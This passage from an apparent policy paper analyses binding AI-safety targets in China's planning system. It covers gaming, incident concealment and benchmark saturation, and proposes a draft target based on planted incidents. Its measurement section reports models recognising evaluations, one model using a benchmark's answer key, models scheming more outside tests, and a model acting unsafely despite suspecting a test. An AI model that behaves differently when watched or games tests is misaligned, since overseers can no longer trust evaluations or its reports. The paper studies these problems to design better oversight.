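| Ceiling on reported incidents | Provincial and city leaders, companies | The regulator, from companies' own reports | Keep quiet, or call the incident minor | Concealment |
| Pass rate on safety tests | Companies | Company staff or a testing institute | Train the model on similar questions, or make it refuse more | Box-ticking |
| Share of advanced models evaluated before release | Companies | The office that registers models | Call a new model an update, or run a shallow test | Box-ticking |
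| Share of AI spending that goes to safety | Companies, city governments | Auditors | Relabel other spending | Mostly box-ticking, with some longer horizon |
| Readiness | Companies, regulators | Whoever runs the drills | Rehearse the drill, or start the clock late | Longer horizon if drills come unannounced, otherwise box-ticking |

A company can raise its pass rate without making its model much safer, because a model that refuses more of everything also refuses more harmful requests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of safety, security and privacy tests, found a rank correlation of 0.84 between safety scores and refusals of harmless questions across the models it covers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent on safety but answered only 78 to 84 per cent of harmless questions that looked risky. A pass-rate target would need a cap on refusals, like the one in the 2025 standard for chatbots.

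The third candidate depends almost entirely on definitions. Suppose the companies in a city release ten advanced models in a year and evaluate six. If they reclassify three of the other four as updates to older models, they have evaluated six out of seven, or 86 per cent instead of 60. They also decide what an evaluation covers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' own safety policies, gave one developer 0 per cent for justifying the risks it had left out, including chemical, nuclear and radiological ones. Such a developer could skip those dangers and still count its model as evaluated. A target that applies at release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

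Spending is easier to count but also easy to relabel. A company that spends 1 billion yuan on AI, including 20 million on safety, has a safety share of 2 per cent. If it also counts the 30 million it already pays staff to screen chatbot answers for banned political content, the share rises to 5 per cent without any change in what the company does. But unlike a good test score, money can pay for people and equipment that remain after a manager leaves, so a spending target might do some lasting good even if part of the reported spending is relabelled.

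A company can fake readiness by choosing when to start the clock. Suppose an engineer notices at 9 a.m. on Monday that somebody has copied part of a model. A manager "confirms" the incident at 3 p.m. on Wednesday, and the company reports it at 4 p.m. The company can then claim that it reported within an hour of confirmation, although 55 hours had passed since the engineer's discovery.

### Why a clean record shows little

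Since disasters are what everybody wants to avoid, a drafter might simply forbid them and count them. But they are too rare. Suppose a careful company has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 3 per cent chance. Their chances of getting through a five-year plan without one are

$$0.99^5\approx 0.95\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.97^5\approx 0.86$$

so both will probably finish with a perfect record. A superior who began by thinking a company equally likely to be careful or careless would, after five clean years, put the chance that it is careful at about 53 per cent. Being 95 per cent sure would take about 144 clean years.

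A disaster is stronger evidence, but it comes only after the harm is done, and it can still mislead. With the same starting assumption, a company that has had at least one disaster in five years has about a 74 per cent chance of being careless. It would be harsh to end somebody's career on that basis, because a superior who punished every such company would be punishing a careful one about a quarter of the time.

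Pooling the companies helps a little. With ten companies, the industry has a 61 per cent chance of five clean years if all are careful and a 22 per cent chance if all are careless. Pooled results therefore give some information about the industry as a whole, but an assessment has to judge one company or one city.

The 1 and 3 per cent figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. CAICT gives the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons as an example of an event whose probability companies find hard to calculate.

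The death ceilings did not have this problem, because an average province had about 3,000 accidental deaths a year and a superior could have learned a lot from an honest count. A drafter could get a similarly informative count from near misses, such as an AI agent getting past a restriction before anyone stops it. If a careful company averages ten serious near misses a year and a careless one averages thirty, luck typically moves those totals by about three and five, so it will seldom hide the difference even in a single year. But the superior learns about near misses only if companies report them.

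### When it pays to hide an incident

An official or manager who learns of an incident can report it and accept a penalty *R*, or hide it and risk a larger penalty *H*. If *p* is the chance that someone finds out, hiding pays when

$$pH<R$$

Suppose the chance of discovery *p* is 0.2, the penalty for a hidden incident that is discovered *H* is 40, and the penalty for reporting *R* is 10. The expected penalty for hiding is 8, which is less than the penalty for reporting, so the official hides the incident. If *p* rises to 0.3, the expected penalty for hiding rises to 12 and the official reports. Halving *R* to 5 also leads the official to report, because the expected penalty for hiding is still 8.

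A ceiling gives officials more reason to hide an incident when reporting it would break the ceiling. Suppose an official normally loses only 6 by reporting an incident, and so would report it under the original *p* and *H*. Now add a ceiling of five incidents a year, with a penalty of 20 for exceeding it. The official loses 26 by reporting the sixth incident. If the official hides it and is found out, the loss is 60, because the discovery also breaks the ceiling. The official will therefore hide it unless the chance of discovery is above 43 per cent. Once the ceiling is broken, the official again loses only 6 by reporting a seventh. This fits the way provinces' reported deaths clustered just under their ceilings.

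Short postings also encourage concealment. Suppose a hidden incident has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light each year, and officials escape the penalty once they move to another job. An official with three years left has a 27 per cent chance of being discovered in office, so the expected penalty for hiding the incident is 10.8, compared with 10 for reporting it, and the official reports. With two years left, the chance falls to 19 per cent and the expected penalty to 7.6, so the official hides it. A penalty that follows officials to their next post would remedy this.

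Each way of making reporting more attractive than hiding has a drawback. A lighter penalty for reporting also lets careless people off more lightly. A heavier penalty for hiding gives those who have already hidden something more reason to destroy evidence or pay for silence, as the managers of the Lijiawa mine did. Raising the chance of discovery has the fewest drawbacks, and it may not take much. If three people know about an incident and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent, just above the 25 per cent at which hiding stops being worthwhile in the original example. Safe channels for employees could therefore raise the chance of discovery as much as a large team of inspectors would.

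The inequality leaves out conscience, though many people report incidents because they think they should. It also assumes the official can estimate *p*. For AI, *p* is probably low, because a model that gets around a control inside a company does not cause a power cut or a death that outsiders would notice.

### How well anyone can measure AI safety

If counting disasters fails and counting incidents encourages underreporting, the obvious alternative is to test the models. But CAICT calls the means of identifying and testing AI risks seriously inadequate. It adds that the industry has not agreed on a set of safety tests, so results from different institutions are hard to compare.

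Some tests have stopped separating good models from bad ones. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a suite of tests that developers and buyers can use to compare models. Four of its datasets check whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, the 81 models passed 92 to 94 per cent of items on average, and almost every model passed almost every item. If planners had set a five-year target of 90 per cent on one of those three datasets, most companies would have met it on the first day.

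Models still had room to improve on the fourth dataset, HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 per cent, but its score combines several different tendencies to refuse. Stewart and colleagues predicted which items each model would pass much more accurately when they allowed for separate tendencies, such as one for direct requests and one for copyrighted text, than when they assumed a single one. This matters for a target because 100 of the 398 items they analysed concern copyright and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A company whose model passed half the copyright items could gain about 13 points by training it to refuse all of them, without making it any less willing to help with a weapon.

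Tests of general ability become outdated in the same way. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several developers no longer report scores on MMLU, an older knowledge test on which the best models score above 90 per cent. A missing score may mean that the test has become too easy, or that the developer chose not to publish it. A plan that named a particular test could be stuck with an outdated one until 2030, because the planning law makes an approved plan hard to change.

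The harder problem is that models can recognise a test. In March 2026 the American company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and had found and used the answer key. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and other evidence. Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal workings and found signs that it thought it was being tested in about 26 per cent of the problems in a coding test, 16 per cent of those in a test of destructive coding, and under 1 per cent of real conversations. Work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour, since suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour.

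Vishwarupe and colleagues define the gap as the rate of some behaviour in test conditions minus the rate in ordinary use:

$$\text{ED}=P_T-P_D$$

In their example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of tests and passes because the limit is 10 per cent. If testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, ED is −0.20 and the model schemes in 25 per cent of ordinary use. They also prove that an average score over both settings cannot reveal the gap. A model that behaves perfectly in every test and badly in all ordinary use has the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both settings.

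If a test shows that a model can help someone make a weapon, that finding holds whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested. But recognition can invalidate a finding that dangerous behaviour is rarer than some limit, and a pass on a safety target is a finding of this kind.

The size of the gap in practice remains unclear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, both in chat and while controlling a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. If it suspected a test in a fifth of its runs, the measured unsafe rate would be about 36 per cent instead of 39, which is a modest error. In one run, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it carried out the dangerous pour anyway.

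Chinese institutions are working on measuring AI risks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and strategic deception, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory reported this uncertainty honestly, but a company with a binding target to meet would want "cannot rule out" to count as a pass.

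CAICT leads a separate set of tests, run with more than 30 partner organisations and containing over a million test items. The tests first covered banned content, data security and social ethics, and the 2025 version adds a category for frontier risks. CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that, unlike its British and American counterparts, the association did not appear set up to test models itself, and that the quality of its members' tests was sometimes unclear.

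In May 2026 the market regulator and the NDRC issued a guideline on AI metrology, the science of measurement. Xinhua reported that it calls for AI performance to be "measurable, comparable and traceable", for reference datasets and national measurement centres, and for research on monitoring the internal states of AI systems. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang 2026) quotes the regulator's view that the sector is turning from scale to quality. The guideline is mainly concerned with reliable performance in 14 fields such as medicine and transport, so it does not give planners a measure of catastrophic risk. But the NDRC also runs the binding targets, so if it wanted one for AI safety, it could develop the measures before 2030 and put a binding target in the next plan, instead of starting late as ministries did in 2006.

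Universities are developing measures of AI governance. *Stride Toward the Measurable AI Governance* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, argues that governance lacks a common "yardstick" and proposes a quantified framework for comparing countries. *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), from CGAIG, a centre at Fudan University, is an index of AI governance with an emphasis on the global South. Indices like these could show which governments have rules and institutions, but not whether a particular model is dangerous.

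### What a target could add

With measurement this weak, the best argument for a binding target is the organisation it would create. As the energy target did for the development commissions, an AI target could leave behind a reporting office, trained inspectors and a testing budget that a new minister would inherit. Without a target, money tends to go elsewhere. The Tsinghua institute calls spending on AI safety severely inadequate and says capital goes to development because the returns are visible and quick. It expects public comparisons to push governments and investors towards the neglected work.

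If planners keep a target from one plan to the next, as they have kept the carbon goal, it can also outlast a mayor or a company's head of safety. That gives both of them some reason to start slow work, such as securing the computers that store a model.

A binding safety target could also balance the national goals for spreading AI, which are numerical, while the safety instructions are not. But the theory of multiple tasks suggests a simpler remedy, weakening the reward for the measured task. The government could soften the adoption goals, or ensure that no city fails its assessment for missing them, without inventing a number for safety. The policy does not currently tie adoption to officials' assessments. If it did, the case for a counterweight would be much stronger.

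Even a badly gamed target has some value as a warning when it is missed. Fisman and Wang compare the death ceilings with company accounts, where managers adjust reported profits to reach a target and miss it only when the business is in terrible shape. Similarly, an AI company that failed a safety test after practising the questions would warrant an immediate inspection.

### What could go wrong

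The most serious objection is that the target would crowd out better work. A company with a good safety team already does many things that nobody counts, such as looking for odd behaviour without a fixed plan. If the company is bound to a pass rate, the team will spend its time on the pass rate instead. Most local governments do little on severe AI risks, so a target has little to displace there. The same target could therefore harm a careful company and help an inactive city office, and much of the disagreement about binding targets for AI arises because some people are thinking of the company and others of the city office.

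Strong pressure on a flawed measure can also make things worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) sets out the conditions. A test score can be treated as true safety plus error. If true safety has larger extremes than the error, pushing the score higher still selects safer models. If the error has larger extremes, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further pressure can lower true safety. AI tests may well be in the second group, since a model that recognises a test could in principle score perfectly however it behaves elsewhere. This is a reason to keep the stakes moderate, as Holmström and Milgrom's model implies for noisy measures. It counts against a one-vote veto, but not against a target with milder consequences.

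A passed target might reassure leaders who ought to be worried. The minister would see 31 green boxes, or 20 companies above 90 per cent, and move on to something else. Publishing what the tests cannot show would help somewhat, but busy people will read the number first, however the plan is worded.

Leaders might also set the target too low to matter. Singer and colleagues conclude that Chinese leaders have signalled concern about AI safety while putting growth first. Companies would also argue for easy targets, as provinces did over energy. An easy target could still lead to the creation of the reporting office, which could outlast the target. That seems a fair reason to accept an easy target in a first plan, but not in a second.

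A ceiling on incidents would also give officials more reason to hide an AI disaster, though they would sometimes do so without one. This problem seems to have no adequate solution for targets that count incidents, so a drafter should avoid them.

### A draft that is harder to fake

The draft target below is meant to keep the benefits of a binding target while removing the easiest ways to cheat. It uses incidents that inspectors plant to measure how well a company notices and reports trouble.

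1. Each company on a central list of advanced developers, counted as a whole business group, must report at least 90 per cent of planted incidents within 24 hours of the first trace in its logs.
2. Inspectors whom the centre chooses and pays plant about 20 incidents a year in each company, at times its staff do not know.
3. Incidents that a company reports, planted or real, never count against it in the assessment. Managers who hide one face a personal penalty that follows them to their next job.
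4. Outside evaluators test each advanced model before release and before wide internal use. They write new questions, compare the model's behaviour in test-like and ordinary settings, and publish the difference. There is no pass mark.
5. City regulators answer for how fast they pass a report on, and the responsible ministry answers for how fast it acts.

A planted incident could be an attempt to copy a dummy file marked as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a test agent contacting a server it has no permission to reach. The inspectors know how many incidents they planted, so a company cannot improve its score by not reporting them, as it could with an ordinary incident count. Colleges in the Gujarat experiment checked auditors in a similar way, by repeating their readings without warning.

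Planting incidents also provides enough cases to judge a company by, even though real disasters are rare. A company that catches 95 per cent of planted incidents would report at least 18 out of 20 about 92 per cent of the time, while one that catches 70 per cent would do so only about 4 per cent of the time. Inspectors could tell the two apart after a single year, which they could hardly do from a century of disaster records. Starting the clock at the first trace in the logs prevents the trick with Monday and Wednesday, as long as inspectors can read the logs themselves.

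The draft has no single overall score. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a similar design, with separate thresholds so that high accuracy cannot make up for weak control, and logs and other records to support every claim. As in the carbon assessment, each threshold adds a point where a small difference in performance can sharply change the consequences, so the consequences should rise in steps. A company that reports 17 of 20 planted incidents might face more of them the following year, and one that reports ten might have to delay its next release.

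A company would still look for shortcuts, such as automatically forwarding every alert to the regulator, which would catch all 20 planted incidents without anyone understanding them. A limit on useless reports would stop this, but it would also slightly penalize reporting again, so the limit would have to be generous. Somebody inside the company has to agree to the inspections, and that person could warn the security team. Inspectors could check whether the company responds suspiciously faster to planted incidents than to real ones.

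The remaining weakness is that inspectors can plant only the failures they have thought of. They would probably start with the dangers listed by existing "red line" initiatives, which according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include self-replication without permission, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with weapons. A model might fail in a new way and leave traces that nobody has learned to recognize, even at a company with an excellent record on the known failures. The developer that scored zero for justifying its exclusions also scored zero on looking for unknown risks, because its policy described no procedure for finding them before release. Inspectors could spend part of their time on open-ended searches for unknown risks, but nobody could score them on it, and officials tend to neglect unscored work.
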